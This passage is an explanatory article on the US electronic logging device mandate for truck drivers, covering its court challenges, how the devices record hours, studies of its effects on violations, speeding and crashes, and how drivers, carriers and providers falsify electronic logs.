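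### The owner-operators' challenge

OOIDA went back to court at once and argued in its brief that the devices would not improve safety and that the rule violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches (Heavy Duty Trucking's *OOIDA Challenges ELD Mandate as Unconstitutional* (2016)). The appeals court that had struck down the 2010 rule upheld this one in October 2016.

One of OOIDA's arguments was that the new devices would let drivers go on falsifying the hours they spend on loading and other non-driving work. Congress had asked for devices that record duty status "automatically", but these detect only driving, and the driver still has to enter other work by hand. The court answered that a fully automatic device would need constant video or sensors on the driver's body, and that Congress would have said so if it had intended such an intrusion. OOIDA was right about the gap,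 and FMCSA acknowledged it by keeping the requirement for supporting documents. But closing the gap would have required far more of the surveillance OOIDA objected to.

FMCSA now defined harassment as a carrier using information from the device in a way that the carrier knew, or should have known, would lead a driver to break the hours limits or drive while impaired. The agency also added a complaints procedure and a fine. It required devices to have a mute function, so that messages would not wake sleeping drivers, and to keep the original record when anyone edited it.

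OOIDA thought the definition too narrow, since a carrier could press a driver to continue through dangerous weather without breaking the hours limits. Hamilton replied that the ban on driving while impaired covers impairment from any cause. That seems optimistic, because bad weather can make driving dangerous even for an alert driver. Levy describes how a dispatcher who can see a weather channel and the driver's data may overrule the driver's judgement that the road is unsafe.

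The court also rejected OOIDA's complaint about costs, because Congress had ordered the rule regardless of cost. On confidentiality, it accepted that FMCSA would not hold the logs itself and would remove personal details from any evidence before publishing it.

The constitutional argument failed because the government has long regulated trucking closely. In such industries, officers may inspect without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the rules limit what officers may do. The court found that the government had a substantial interest in safety and that widespread false logs made the inspections necessary. The rules let officers look only at the hours data and use it only to enforce the hours limits. Officers had also inspected paper logs without warrants for decades, and more accurate records did not make the inspections less reasonable.

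This is a good answer to the objection about police, but it does not address tracking by employers, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. Levy notes that carriers can add software that follows a truck minute by minute and reports hard braking, neither of which the federal rule requires.

OOIDA asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the rule provided an adequate substitute for a warrant (FreightWaves, *OOIDA asks Supreme Court to review ELD mandate case*). The court declined to hear the case on 12 June 2017, which made the earlier ruling final (Holland & Knight, 2017).

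Small carriers continued to lobby Congress. Three weeks before the deadline, DiGiacomo (2017), a trucker with almost 40 years' experience, told a House committee that recorders make drivers rush. In the early 1990s he worked for a company that dismissed drivers who exceeded the limits more than once in a year. Once, when he was stuck behind a slow dump truck and running out of hours, he overtook it and narrowly missed an oncoming vehicle. For the last stretch, he repeatedly stopped in the road and pressed the "on duty, not driving" button before the recorder could register that he was driving.

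Much of his testimony is an objection to the hours limits, which also applied to drivers with paper logs. IIHS had noticed the same thing in 2000, when it quoted a driver who opposed the new rules because 80 percent of truckers did not keep legal logbooks. But paper logs had let a driver ten minutes from a delivery finish the trip and still record a legal day. An accurate recorder removed that option without giving the driver more time. FMCSA began requiring electronic logs on 18 December 2017, although carriers with older recorders could keep them for another two years.

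## How an electronic logging device records hours

An electronic logging device records driving time from the truck's engine instead of relying on the driver to report it. Drivers still report their other work and their sleep, so those entries can be wrong even when the driving time is accurate.

FMCSA's technical standard, an appendix to the hours rules, lists what every device must record and how. Makers can meet it with a fixed unit, a portable one or an addition to a carrier's existing fleet-management system. In 2015 FMCSA cited a $500 device with no monthly fee that a driver could unplug and move to another truck.

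### One working day

Suppose a driver starts at 6 a.m., spends two hours inspecting and loading the truck, drives four hours to a warehouse, unloads for three hours, drives another four and parks for the night at 7 p.m.

| Time | What happens | What the device records by itself | What the driver enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | Logs in, starts the engine, inspects and loads | Login, engine start | On duty, not driving |
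| 8 a.m. | Drives off | Driving | Nothing |
| 9, 10 and 11 a.m. | On the road | Time, location, miles, engine hours | Nothing |
| Noon | Arrives and unloads | Time and place of the change | On duty, not driving |
| 3 p.m. | Drives off | Driving | Nothing |
| 4, 5 and 6 p.m. | On the road | Time, location, miles, engine hours | Nothing |
| 7 p.m. | Parks and goes to bed | Engine shutdown, time and place of the change | Sleeper berth |

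The carrier creates each driver's account from the details on the driver's licence. The device must not allow a second account for the same licence at the same carrier, which prevents the most direct electronic equivalent of keeping two logbooks.

The device must be fully working within a minute of the engine receiving power. It reads four things from the engine's control computer: whether the engine is running, whether the truck is moving, the odometer and the engine's total hours. When the truck passes a set speed of at most 5 miles an hour, the device switches the driver's status to driving. The status stays on driving during short stops, such as at a red light. After the truck has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to confirm that they are still driving. If the driver doesn't respond within a minute, it changes the status to on duty, not driving.

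The device must not switch a driver to off-duty or sleeper-berth status automatically. A driver who falls asleep without changing status therefore loses hours until someone corrects the log.

While the vehicle is moving, the device saves an entry whenever an hour has passed without one. Each entry gives the location to within about a mile. The entries also give officers the miles and times they once had to piece together to check a paper log.

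At the end of each day, the driver reviews the log, fills in anything missing and selects "Agree" under a statement that the entries are "true and correct". The driver then has 13 days to submit the log to the carrier.

If an officer stops the truck, the driver presses a single button or icon to start transferring the records. The device produces a file covering that day and the previous seven. It must be able to send the file by both web transfer and email, or by both USB and Bluetooth. In case the transfer fails, it must also be able to print the same information or show it on a screen that the officer can read from outside the cab.

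Drivers also used to have to carry the device's manual, and more than 3,000 violated this requirement in 2024. FMCSA's *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator’s Manual* (2026) removed it because most devices have a built-in manual and drivers must know how to operate the devices anyway.

### What the device senses and what the driver declares

The driver in the example worked for 13 hours, 8 of them driving. If the driver had selected "sleeper berth" at noon and then unloaded the truck, the device would still have recorded those 8 hours correctly. But the log would show only 10 hours of work, and the weekly total would be 3 hours too low.

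The false entry could also lengthen the driver's day. Under the split-rest rule, 3 hours in the berth pause the 14-hour window if the driver later spends at least 7 more there. With an accurate log, the driver would have to stop driving by 8 p.m. The false entry would let the driver continue until 10 p.m., when the 11 driving hours would run out, and then take 7 hours in the berth instead of 10 hours off.

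Even driving time depends partly on what the driver declares. Before setting off, a driver can select "personal use", which records the time as "off duty", or "yard moves", for moving trucks around a depot, which records it as "on duty, not driving". The carrier must first enable each option for that driver. During personal use, the device records the location only to within about 10 miles and leaves the mileage out of its routine entries. It still records the odometer whenever the engine starts or stops, so an officer can work out the distance driven but not the reason for the trip.

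The device also relies on drivers to identify themselves by logging in. Engine data shows that the truck is moving while an account is logged in, but not who is driving.

Still, an accurate driving record limits how much a driver can falsify the rest of the log. A driver who has driven more than 70 hours in eight days without a restart has broken the weekly cap, whatever the log shows for the other hours. And if a truck with one driver never stands still for 7 hours in a row, the driver can't have had a legal night's rest.

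OOIDA thought the benefit was much smaller. It argued that the device's only real advantage over paper was catching drivers who drove more than 11 hours, which it said made up just 0.9 percent of hours violations in 2009. FMCSA replied that OOIDA had misread the figure, which was the share of all inspections that found such a violation. About 5.8 percent of inspections led to an out-of-service order over hours, so the agency calculated that excess driving featured in roughly 16 percent of those cases. FMCSA was right about the percentages, but even its figure probably understates the problem, because inspectors using paper logs missed the violations that drivers hid successfully.

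Time spent loading, waiting and resting still has to be checked against documents. Carriers must keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's day, such as dispatch records and messages sent through a fleet system. If there are more than eight, the ones the carrier keeps must include the earliest and the latest. Drivers don't have to carry the documents in the truck, so a roadside officer may see none of them.

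### Edits that leave the original in place

Drivers sometimes forget to change their status, so the device must let them correct it. FMCSA's standard gives "Forgot to switch to SB. Correcting here" as a sample note, where SB stands for sleeper berth. A driver could enter the same note whether they had slept or spent the time unloading.

When someone edits an entry, the device keeps the original, marks it as changed and adds the new one beside it, labelled with who made it. The file sent to an officer includes both. Each edit needs a note explaining it, but the note can be as short as four characters.

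Some entries can't be edited at all, including the hourly records, logins, engine starts and stops, and malfunctions. No one may shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically, and that time can be reassigned in only two cases. If nobody was logged in, whoever was driving can claim the time. If two drivers share a truck and the device credited the wrong one, they can swap the time, provided each is listed as co-driver in the other's log and both confirm the change.

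A carrier may suggest corrections only after the driver has submitted the log. The driver must accept or reject each one, and must certify that day's log again after accepting a correction. Rejected suggestions stay on file. These rules protect drivers from carriers that alter logs without their knowledge, but protect them less from carriers that tell them what to accept. FMCSA forbids carriers to coerce drivers into false certification, though a driver who fears losing work may not complain.

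### Unidentified driving and malfunctions

If someone drives without logging in, the device shows a warning and records the trip under an "Unidentified Driver" account. The next driver to log in must claim the time or state that it belongs to someone else. The carrier must then assign it to the right driver or explain why it can't, and keep the record for six months.

If a device records more than 30 minutes of driving in a day with no driver logged in, it shows a warning light to everyone who uses it for the rest of that day and the next seven. Officers receive these unidentified trips as a separate list. A driver who has run out of hours can still drive while logged out, but the device keeps a record of the miles, and somebody has to account for them.

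The device also monitors itself and records a malfunction code when something goes wrong.

| Malfunction | When the device must report it |
|---|---|
| Power | It has missed 30 minutes or more of driving in 24 hours |
| Engine link | It has lost contact with the engine for more than 30 minutes in 24 hours |
| Clock | Its time is more than 10 minutes out |
| Location | It has gone more than an hour in 24 without a valid position |
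| Storage | It can no longer save or retrieve the required records |
| Data transfer | Repeated checks have failed to confirm that transfers work |

Shorter faults with the power or engine link trigger a lesser warning, which the device also records. If a driver unplugs the device for a while, the gap usually shows in the odometer readings, because the mileage at the next recorded engine start is higher than at the last recorded shutdown.

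After a malfunction, the driver must notify the carrier in writing within 24 hours and switch to paper logs. The driver must also reconstruct the past week's logs, unless the driver already has them or can retrieve them from the device. The carrier has eight days to repair the device and can ask FMCSA for more time. During that time, the log is no more reliable than it was before the mandate, except for whatever the device saved before it failed.

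### What the check values can detect

Every duty-status entry carries a check value, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later alters the entry, the code should no longer match.

The device calculates the code by converting the characters in ten fields, including the date, time, location, mileage and username, into numbers and adding them up. It divides the total by 256 and writes the remainder as eight binary digits. It then rotates the digits three places to the left and flips four of them. For example, a total of 700 leaves a remainder of 188, which becomes 38, or 26 in the hexadecimal notation that the file uses. When the device creates a file for an officer, it calculates a similar code for each line and one for the whole file.

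These codes catch simple damage and careless editing. If someone changes noon to 1 p.m., one digit goes up, the total changes and the code no longer matches. But there are only 256 possible codes for an entry, so a random change has about a 1 in 256 chance of leaving the code unchanged.

Addition also ignores the order of the digits. In the file, 10:30 a.m. is 103000 and 1 p.m. is 130000, which has the same digits. Someone could therefore change one time to the other without affecting the code for the entry, the line or the file.

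The larger weakness is that the calculation involves no secret. FMCSA publishes every step and constant in the regulation, so anyone who controls the software can enter a false record and calculate the correct code for it. Entries are also numbered consecutively, so a deleted entry leaves a gap, but software that can delete an entry can also renumber the rest.

A separate authentication value offers stronger protection. The device's maker can create it by signing selected contents of the file with a private cryptographic key, and FMCSA can check the signature with the matching public key. A driver could not forge the signature with a text editor. However, the maker chooses which contents to sign, so the signature may not cover every entry. It can show that a file came from a particular maker's product, but the maker holds the private key and could sign a false log as easily as a true one.

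The technical safeguards therefore mainly restrain drivers and carriers, and only if the device's maker is honest. Evidence against a dishonest maker has to come from outside the device, such as from the truck's odometer, a fuel receipt or a delivery record. If the device copied each entry to an independent party immediately, later changes would be much easier to detect. But that party would then have a running record of the driver's movements, and a driver could still declare work as rest.

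### How makers certify their own devices

Carriers may use only devices on FMCSA's public list. Under the 2015 rule, manufacturers certified their own devices to get them listed. A manufacturer registered on FMCSA's website and declared that each model and software version had passed enough testing to meet the standard. It also supplied a picture, a manual, a summary of malfunctions, instructions for transferring data, a way to verify the authentication value and a statement of how it had tested the product.

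FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Test Plan and Procedures* (2015) set out tests for the devices, but they were not binding, and makers could use any tests they thought suitable. The agency kept its own procedures for investigating a device after a problem came up. Makers that wanted to send logs through its web service had to pass a test, but it checked only the format of their files, so a false log in the right format would pass.

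If FMCSA found a fault, it had to notify the maker, which had 30 days to respond. The agency then made its decision and gave the maker up to 60 days to fix the problem before removing the device from the list. FMCSA added these steps to give makers a fair hearing, but they also allowed a faulty device to stay on the list for about three months after the first notice.

Self-certification probably appealed to FMCSA because testing every model and software update in an outside laboratory would have taken time and raised prices. Makers could start registering devices only about 22 months before the deadline, and small carriers were already complaining about the cost.

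American carmakers also certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. But car buyers want brakes that work, while a carrier that wants to exceed the hours limits may prefer a logging device that doesn't work properly. Device makers therefore face less pressure from customers to be honest, which is a good reason for outside testing. Makers still do not have to submit their devices for independent tests, according to Mondaq (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking reports that FMCSA recently overhauled its vetting in response to fraud but did not require such tests.

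### The phase-in and the exemptions

Carriers could start using the new devices on 16 February 2016, and the deadline for adopting them was 18 December 2017. Those with older recorders, built to the 1988 standard, had until 16 December 2019 to replace them. Between the two deadlines, officers encountered both kinds of electronic log as well as the remaining paper ones.

Drivers don't have to use the device if they need logs on no more than 8 days in 30, if they are delivering the truck itself, or if the truck is from before model year 2000. They must still obey the hours limits and keep paper logs when the rules require them. Someone who makes long trips on eight days a month can therefore record all of them on paper. If short-haul drivers share a truck with drivers who need detailed logs, the carrier can mark the short-haul drivers' accounts as exempt, but the device still records their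 driving.

The text of the rule exempts older trucks based on the vehicle's model year, as shown in the identification number on its registration. But a newer truck may have an older engine, and the device takes its readings from the engine. In practice, the exemption has also covered engines from before 2000. According to Truck Drivers US's *FMCSA Plans Major Shakeup to the ELD Approval Process*, the agency asked in 2022 whether those engines should remain exempt.

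## What the mandate did to compliance, speeding and crashes

In 2015 FMCSA predicted that electronic logs would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The main study of the mandate's first months found that inspectors recorded hours violations much less often among drivers for small carriers, but recorded more unsafe driving. Small carriers' crashes did not fall.

### How FMCSA reached 1,844 crashes

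Crashes are so rare that FMCSA found no statistically reliable effect in the crash records of carriers that already used recorders. Instead, it estimated how much recorders reduce violations of the hours rules, and then how much fewer violations would reduce crashes.

For the first step, FMCSA compared violations per inspection before and after carriers installed recorders. OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA's Regulatory Evaluation of Electronic Logging Devices* (2016), a critique from the owner-operators' association, points out that only five carriers supplied the data. Two had installed recorders because of poor hours ratings, and three had agreed to install them instead of paying penalties for repeated violations. FMCSA based its estimate for the whole industry on three of the five carriers.

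The second step used a peer-reviewed model built on 9.7 million roadside inspections and other interventions between January 2005 and September 2007. For each type of violation, the analysts calculated a daily crash risk by dividing the number of crashes involving drivers with that violation by the number of days driven with it. For example, 50 crashes over a million such days would give a risk of 1 in 20,000 a day. The predicted number of crashes therefore fell as drivers spent fewer days in violation.

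Both steps probably overstate the benefit. In the first, a carrier that installs recorders under threat of a penalty is likely to manage its schedules more strictly as well, and an unusually bad record tends to improve anyway. The second step treats the link between violations and crashes as causal. The OOIDA Foundation notes that mistakes in filling in the log were associated with a higher estimated crash risk than driving past the 11-hour or 14-hour limit. An untidy log does not cause a crash, so the estimates probably reflected the behavior of careless drivers and carriers, who would be no less careless with a recorder.

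Even if the forecast was right, it would be hard to confirm from national death counts, because 26 deaths is about 0.5% of the yearly truck-crash deaths in FMCSA's 2003 analysis.

OOIDA also warned before the rule was final that recorders would probably pressure drivers to speed, and that the forecast left this out. FMCSA replied that its rules already prohibited carriers from scheduling runs that drivers could complete only by speeding. That prohibition does little to stop an owner-operator who decides alone to drive faster.

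### Small carriers before and after the mandate

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested the mandate's effects. Many of the largest carriers had installed recorders years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group for smaller carriers, which mostly waited until the law required the devices. If crashes rose by 10 percent at small carriers and 3 percent at large ones, for example, the researchers would attribute the 7-percentage-point difference to the mandate.

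The study covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Enforcement of the mandate was light from 18 December 2017 to 31 March 2018 and became strict on 1 April, when penalties for driving without a device increased.

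After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to crashes at large carriers, and may have risen.

Many press reports quote different figures, from an earlier draft by the same researchers, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (2019). They broke down the draft's results by carrier size in an article of their own, MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

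| 2019 draft | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections with an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before, 8.0% under light enforcement, 6.0% under strict | Fell | Very few throughout |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week, 2018 against 2017 | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week, 2018 against 2017 | Up 11.6% | Up by about as much | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

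Intentional violations include false logs, missing logs and driving past the daily limits. Supply Chain Dive reported that the share of inspections with an hours violation, across all carriers, fell from 6 percent to 3.8 percent and then to 2.5 percent.

Two figures of about 43 percent are easy to confuse. The published paper reports a 43 percent fall in hours violations at single-truck carriers, while the draft reports a 43.4 percent rise in owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations, from 248 a week to 356. The draft figure is a raw change in counts, so it includes any increase that would have happened without the mandate. The published estimate of 26 percent is a better guide to the mandate's effect on unsafe-driving violations.

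The study's strongest evidence is on compliance. Violations fell when the mandate began and again when enforcement tightened, and they fell most at the carriers that had to change most. A general trend would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Owner-operators' violations then levelled off at 5 to 6 percent of inspections. The researchers suggest that some drivers still found it worth breaking the limits because officers inspect any one driver so rarely.

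### From long hours to speeding

The researchers explain the rise in unsafe driving with an idea from criminology called offence displacement. When the authorities watch one kind of offence more closely, some offenders switch to another that is harder to detect or that fewer people are looking for.

Suppose a trucker paid by the mile used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour, and wrote 11 hours in the paper log. With an accurate recorder, the driver must either give up 60 miles of pay or average more than 65 miles an hour. Traffic delays also matter more than they did, because the driver can no longer make up for them by driving an extra hour and leaving it out of the log.

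Anyone could work out a truck's average speed from the hourly entries in its electronic log, but officers may use them only to enforce the hours limits, so the entries do not deter speeding.

The differences between carriers support this explanation. Unsafe driving rose most among owner-operators, less among carriers with a few trucks, and least among large carriers. Owner-operators also had the most hours-of-service violations before the mandate. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott links the extra speeding tickets at small carriers to evidence that the mandate had made those carriers less productive.

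Both sides had expected drivers to lose miles. J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, argued in its comments on the rule that drivers who complained about losing miles and income were admitting that they broke the limits. The company was probably right, but drivers who stood to lose income also had a reason to look for another way to keep it.

Speeding may not have been the only response to the mandate. The University of Arkansas summary suggests studying whether some firms switched to exempt trucks with engines from before 2000, which are less reliable and use more fuel.

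Whether displacement made the roads more dangerous depends on how the risks of fatigue and speeding compare. According to the same summary, research has found only a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger link between unsafe driving and those crashes. But police reports often miss fatigue, so crash records would show a weaker link for fatigue even if it were as dangerous as unsafe driving.

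The researchers proposed more flexible hours limits, particularly for small carriers whose drivers lose time at warehouses. Large carriers can leave spare trailers with their customers, so a driver can drop one trailer and pick up another, while an owner-operator has to wait for workers to load or unload the truck. FMCSA loosened several limits in September 2020. The researchers also advised managers to watch for drivers accumulating unsafe-driving violations.

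### Other explanations for the results

Small carriers may have crashed more in 2018 because they drove more. If owner-operators' crash rate per mile had stayed the same, 11.6 percent more miles would explain the whole rise in their crashes. The researchers adjusted for freight volume using the Cass index, a national measure based on freight spending, and for new carriers using federal registration data. Small carriers still showed no improvement. But a national index can't show whether small carriers took a larger share of the freight, and registrations don't show how far each truck travelled that year. This leaves some doubt about whether the risk per mile rose.

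More recorded speeding could also reflect more policing. FMCSA's inspectors had said that they spent most of their enforcement time checking whether drivers had logged their driving time accurately. If electronic logs freed some of that time, officers may have used it to catch speeders. They may also have stopped more small trucks to check for the new devices. Either would raise the number of recorded unsafe-driving violations even if driving had not changed. This objection does not apply to the crash figures, which do not depend on an officer choosing to stop a truck.

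The data end only eight and a half months after the mandate began and five months after strict enforcement started. Drivers who rushed in the first summer may later have learned to plan their trips better, or may have found speeding worthwhile and continued. The data also cover less than a year before the mandate, which is not much for checking the study's main assumption, that crashes at small and large carriers would have followed the same trend without the mandate.

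Fatigue crashes may also be too rare for the study to detect a reduction in them. By FMCSA's central estimate in 2003, full compliance with the old limits would have prevented only 1.6 percent of the deaths it analysed. If crashes followed the same proportion, even recorders that produced full compliance would have reduced them by less than 2 percent. The reduction might be larger at small carriers, which broke the limits more often, but ordinary variation in weekly crash counts could still hide it. The fact that crashes did not fall is therefore weak evidence that the mandate did nothing about fatigue. The increase in unsafe driving is a better reason to doubt the forecast, because the forecast did not account for it.

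### Why an earlier study found fewer crashes

A 2014 Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for FMCSA, which compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers, was more encouraging. According to FMCSA, trucks with recorders had significantly fewer crashes overall, fewer crashes that the driver could have prevented, and about half the rate of hours violations. FMCSA cited the study as supporting evidence for its forecast but did not base the forecast on it.

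The study had too little data to show whether recorders affected the more serious crashes that carriers must report to the federal government, or crashes related to fatigue. OOIDA's *The Truth about ELDs* (2021) stresses that the study found no difference in either. This finding does not show that recorders have no effect, but OOIDA has a point, since fatigue crashes are the ones that recorders are supposed to prevent.

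The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Scott and colleagues counted only federally recordable crashes, and the Virginia Tech study found no clear effect on those either. Its favourable result came from a wider set that included minor crashes.

Differences between drivers could explain at least part of that result. The researchers compared trucks within the same carrier, which removes many differences between companies, and adjusted for the year, other safety equipment on the truck, and whether it did long-haul or regional work. But they did not adjust for who was driving. A carrier that installs recorders gradually may start with its newest trucks and give those to its most experienced drivers. If those drivers have 8 crashes a year per 100 trucks and the rest have 10, the trucks with recorders will have a 20 percent lower crash rate even if the recorders have no effect. A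 mandate puts recorders in nearly every truck, including those of the worst drivers, so it would not reproduce that gap.

The carriers were also larger than those the mandate affected most. Nine of the 11 had more than 1,000 trucks and the other two had between 100 and 500, while OOIDA says 97 percent of carriers have 20 or fewer. FMCSA replied that only large carriers had enough trucks of both kinds to compare, and that any bias from their size would affect both groups equally. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it does not show that the result would hold for an owner-operator.

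Recorders could have improved safety at large carriers that chose them and still have led to more speeding at small carriers that were required to use them. A large carrier's fleet-management system often records speeding and hard braking as well as hours, and managers can act on those records. An owner-operator with a basic device has no manager and no speed report. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

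The difference in hours violations may also partly reflect fewer inspections of trucks with electronic recorders. In an OOIDA survey of 2,347 people, 39 percent said they had seen an officer decline to inspect a driver's logs because the truck had an electronic recorder. The Virginia Tech researchers measured violations per mile, so fewer inspections would have looked like better compliance. FMCSA accepted that this was possible, though it thought OOIDA's respondents were unlikely to be representative. It had avoided the problem in its own forecast by counting violations per inspection.

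### What later figures can show

It is still unclear whether the 2021 findings have held. FMCSA (2023) reported to Congress that what it knew of the mandate's costs and benefits was consistent with its 2015 estimates. But FreightWaves' *DOT* quotes the agency as saying that other changes had made the mandate's effect on safety "difficult to tease out". Those changes included the looser limits of 2020, exemptions from the hours rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a new national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. If FMCSA could not separate the mandate's effect from theirs, it had little basis for saying that the safety benefits had met its forecast.

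Overdrive's *FMCSA punts on ELDs' safety effectiveness in Congressional report* notes that truck crashes, injuries and deaths all rose nationally after the mandate, and that 87 percent of respondents to the magazine's polls thought the mandate had hurt safety. But national totals also depend on how much freight trucks carry and how other motorists drive, so they don't settle whether the mandate affected safety. People who answer a trade magazine's poll may also feel more strongly than most drivers. Robin Hutcheson, then head of FMCSA, said no single factor could explain the increase.

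Official figures on violations look better. Patton reports that the share of driver inspections with at least one hours violation fell from 1.3 percent in December 2017 to 0.69 percent in April 2018 and 0.57 percent in June 2019. These percentages are well below those in the 2019 draft, which probably counted violations or inspections differently. FMCSA's later report gave about 0.77 percent for December 2021. If the agency measured the share the same way, some of the early improvement had disappeared by then.

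As with paper logs, falling violations show better compliance only if the logs are accurate. The rise in speeding suggests that much of the improvement was real, since drivers who could still hide extra hours would have had less reason to hurry. But Joe DeLorenzo, FMCSA's chief enforcement officer, said that violations for false logs had not fallen at the same rate as other violations. He thought many drivers were misapplying the rules, though some had also found ways to falsify electronic logs.

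## How electronic logs are falsified

Electronic logs ended the easiest frauds of the paper era, such as filling in the grid a few days late, but false logs are still common. Land Line's *ELD tampering focus of CVSA Roadcheck* (2026) reports that inspectors cited drivers for false logs 58,382 times in 2025, making them the second most cited driver violation. Some of those citations were probably for honest mistakes, but deliberate fraud has become harder to detect.

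Drivers, carrier staff and employees of the device provider can all falsify logs. Drivers and carriers mostly enter false information into a device that works properly. A provider can also rewrite the engine data, which the mandate was supposed to prevent anyone from changing.

### Drivers: personal use and provoked malfunctions

The simplest method is to misuse the personal-use setting, which logs driving time as off duty. A driver who runs out of hours 60 miles short of a warehouse can select this setting and finish the trip. An officer can work out the distance but not the reason for the trip.

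A driver can also drive without logging in. In one example, the log showed a driver in the sleeper berth during an hour when the truck was moving, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1* (2026). The device had recorded the hour as unidentified driving, so an officer who checked the unidentified driving records would find it. The example comes from an early 2026 bulletin by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of North American inspectors and police that sets the criteria for out-of-service orders.

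Making the device malfunction is more effective, because a driver whose device fails may switch to paper logs. A driver could cause a power malfunction by cutting the device's power for long enough. *Hours-of-service cheating hasn’t disappeared in the ELD era. It has simply evolved* describes a truck that Marc Taraso, a police inspector in Halton, Ontario, investigated after a crash. Taraso alleges that the driver deliberately set off a power malfunction, then used paper logs to hide driving time. No court has yet tested the case.

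Taraso complains that the law has "no real teeth" when a device fails, works again after a repair and then fails again. Each failure can look genuine by itself, so an officer would have to notice that the device tends to fail when the driver is running out of hours. That pattern is hard to see in one roadside inspection, which covers only about a week.

### Carriers: invented co-drivers and duplicate accounts

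Carriers create the driver accounts, so they can easily create one for a driver who doesn't exist. When two people share a truck, one can drive while the other sleeps in the berth, so the truck can keep moving for most of the day and night. A lone driver with an invented partner can drive for 11 hours, then log in as the partner and keep driving while the log shows the real driver resting.

The invented partner also explains why the truck never stopped for a night's rest, which would otherwise expose a lone driver. The device records the driving correctly except for the driver's name.

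Taraso alleges that the driver in the Ontario case also falsely listed a co-driver for a trip between Ontario and Virginia. Taraso concluded that the supposed co-driver was in a different vehicle on another trip at the time.

A crash on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia, shows the danger of falsified logs. A truck ran into a slow-moving party bus early in the morning, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's failure to react on fatigue from too much driving and too little sleep. 10-4 Magazine quotes the board's finding that the carrier, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious drivers. In a 2024 report on a truck crash, the board warned FMCSA to tighten the device requirements to prevent false logs, according to *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (Gallagher, 2026).

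A carrier can also give one driver two accounts. The device should refuse a second account for the same licence, but the carrier can get around this by changing the driver's details slightly. In an example from CVSA's bulletin, a driver switches between "John.Appleseed" and "j.appleseed" whenever one account runs out of hours. This is the old trick of keeping two logbooks. The inspector has to prove that both accounts belong to the same person.

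In another of Taraso's investigations, also untested in court, the device recorded no movement for a trip between Niagara Falls and Pennsylvania. The driver or carrier appeared to have entered all the driving later, yet the device reported no malfunction that day. A device that met the standard should have recorded either the driving or a malfunction, so if Taraso is right, the problem was probably in the software itself.

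### Providers: hours on request

Drivers for Extra Mile International, a carrier with about 200 trucks, have said in sworn declarations that a service edited their logs on demand and routinely gave them extra hours, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). Court documents and reporting by Overdrive linked the allegations to the Phoenix ELD device, which FMCSA has removed from its registry.

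The practice reached a much wider audience on 12 April 2026, when CBS's "60 Minutes" reported on Super Ego Holding, a network of trucking and leasing companies based in Serbia and the United States. In CBS News' *The trucking companies evading federal safety enforcement and plaguing U.S. highways*, drivers say managers in Serbia reset their clocks after they had driven the legal limit of 11 hours. FreightWaves' *Legislation targets ‘loophole’ on altering HOS records* quotes a dispatcher saying "we can fix your clock" in a recorded call. Super Ego's lawyers told CBS that it is a leasing company and is not responsible for affiliated carriers and drivers. Super Ego is under federal investigation and faces a class action over drivers' pay.

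A compliant device does not let anyone shorten driving time it recorded automatically, so the managers in that account, who worked for the carriers' network, needed software that would. They could also have assigned the driving to someone else. Patton quotes an industry critic, Meiborg, who says some carriers operating from overseas log in overnight and make it look as if another driver completed part of the trip.

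The U.S. Department of Transportation described further cases in November 2026 but did not name the providers because its investigations were continuing. At one provider, support workers deleted hours of driving and inserted rest while the drivers were still at the wheel. Another provider uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection. In a third case, trucks appeared to travel at up to 130 miles an hour. The department also released a video in which a driver makes a phone call and gets a new 14-hour shift within seconds, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*.

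A careless forger can create impossible speeds by cutting the driving time in a log without changing the distance. A 650-mile trip at 65 miles an hour takes ten hours. If the forger cuts that to five, the truck appears to have averaged 130 miles an hour.

A more careful forger can shift whole days of records. In a case from CVSA's bulletin, a log showed a driver off duty in Arizona for a full day from 9 p.m. on 10 August 2024, but a fuel receipt put the driver in Missouri on 11 August. The inspector found the same fuel stop in the log under 8 August and concluded that somebody had shifted the record back by three days. The Arizona and Missouri locations are 1,304 miles apart, and almost 21 hours of driving were missing from the log. The inspector could not establish when the driver had driven or rested.

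Jeremy Disbrow, a roadside inspection specialist at CVSA, says that people who alter an electronic log typically change the locations, times and other internal data together and leave no sign of an edit. The edit rules and check values don't prevent this because they depend on the provider's own software.

With paper logs, each driver had to falsify a logbook by hand. A provider can now falsify logs for every customer. Disbrow says that carriers sometimes force drivers to take part, and that drivers often tell inspectors they are working 19-hour days or longer. An accurate log gives a tired driver a legal reason to refuse another trip, but the driver loses that reason if a dispatcher can reset the clock.

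### How much tampering inspectors find

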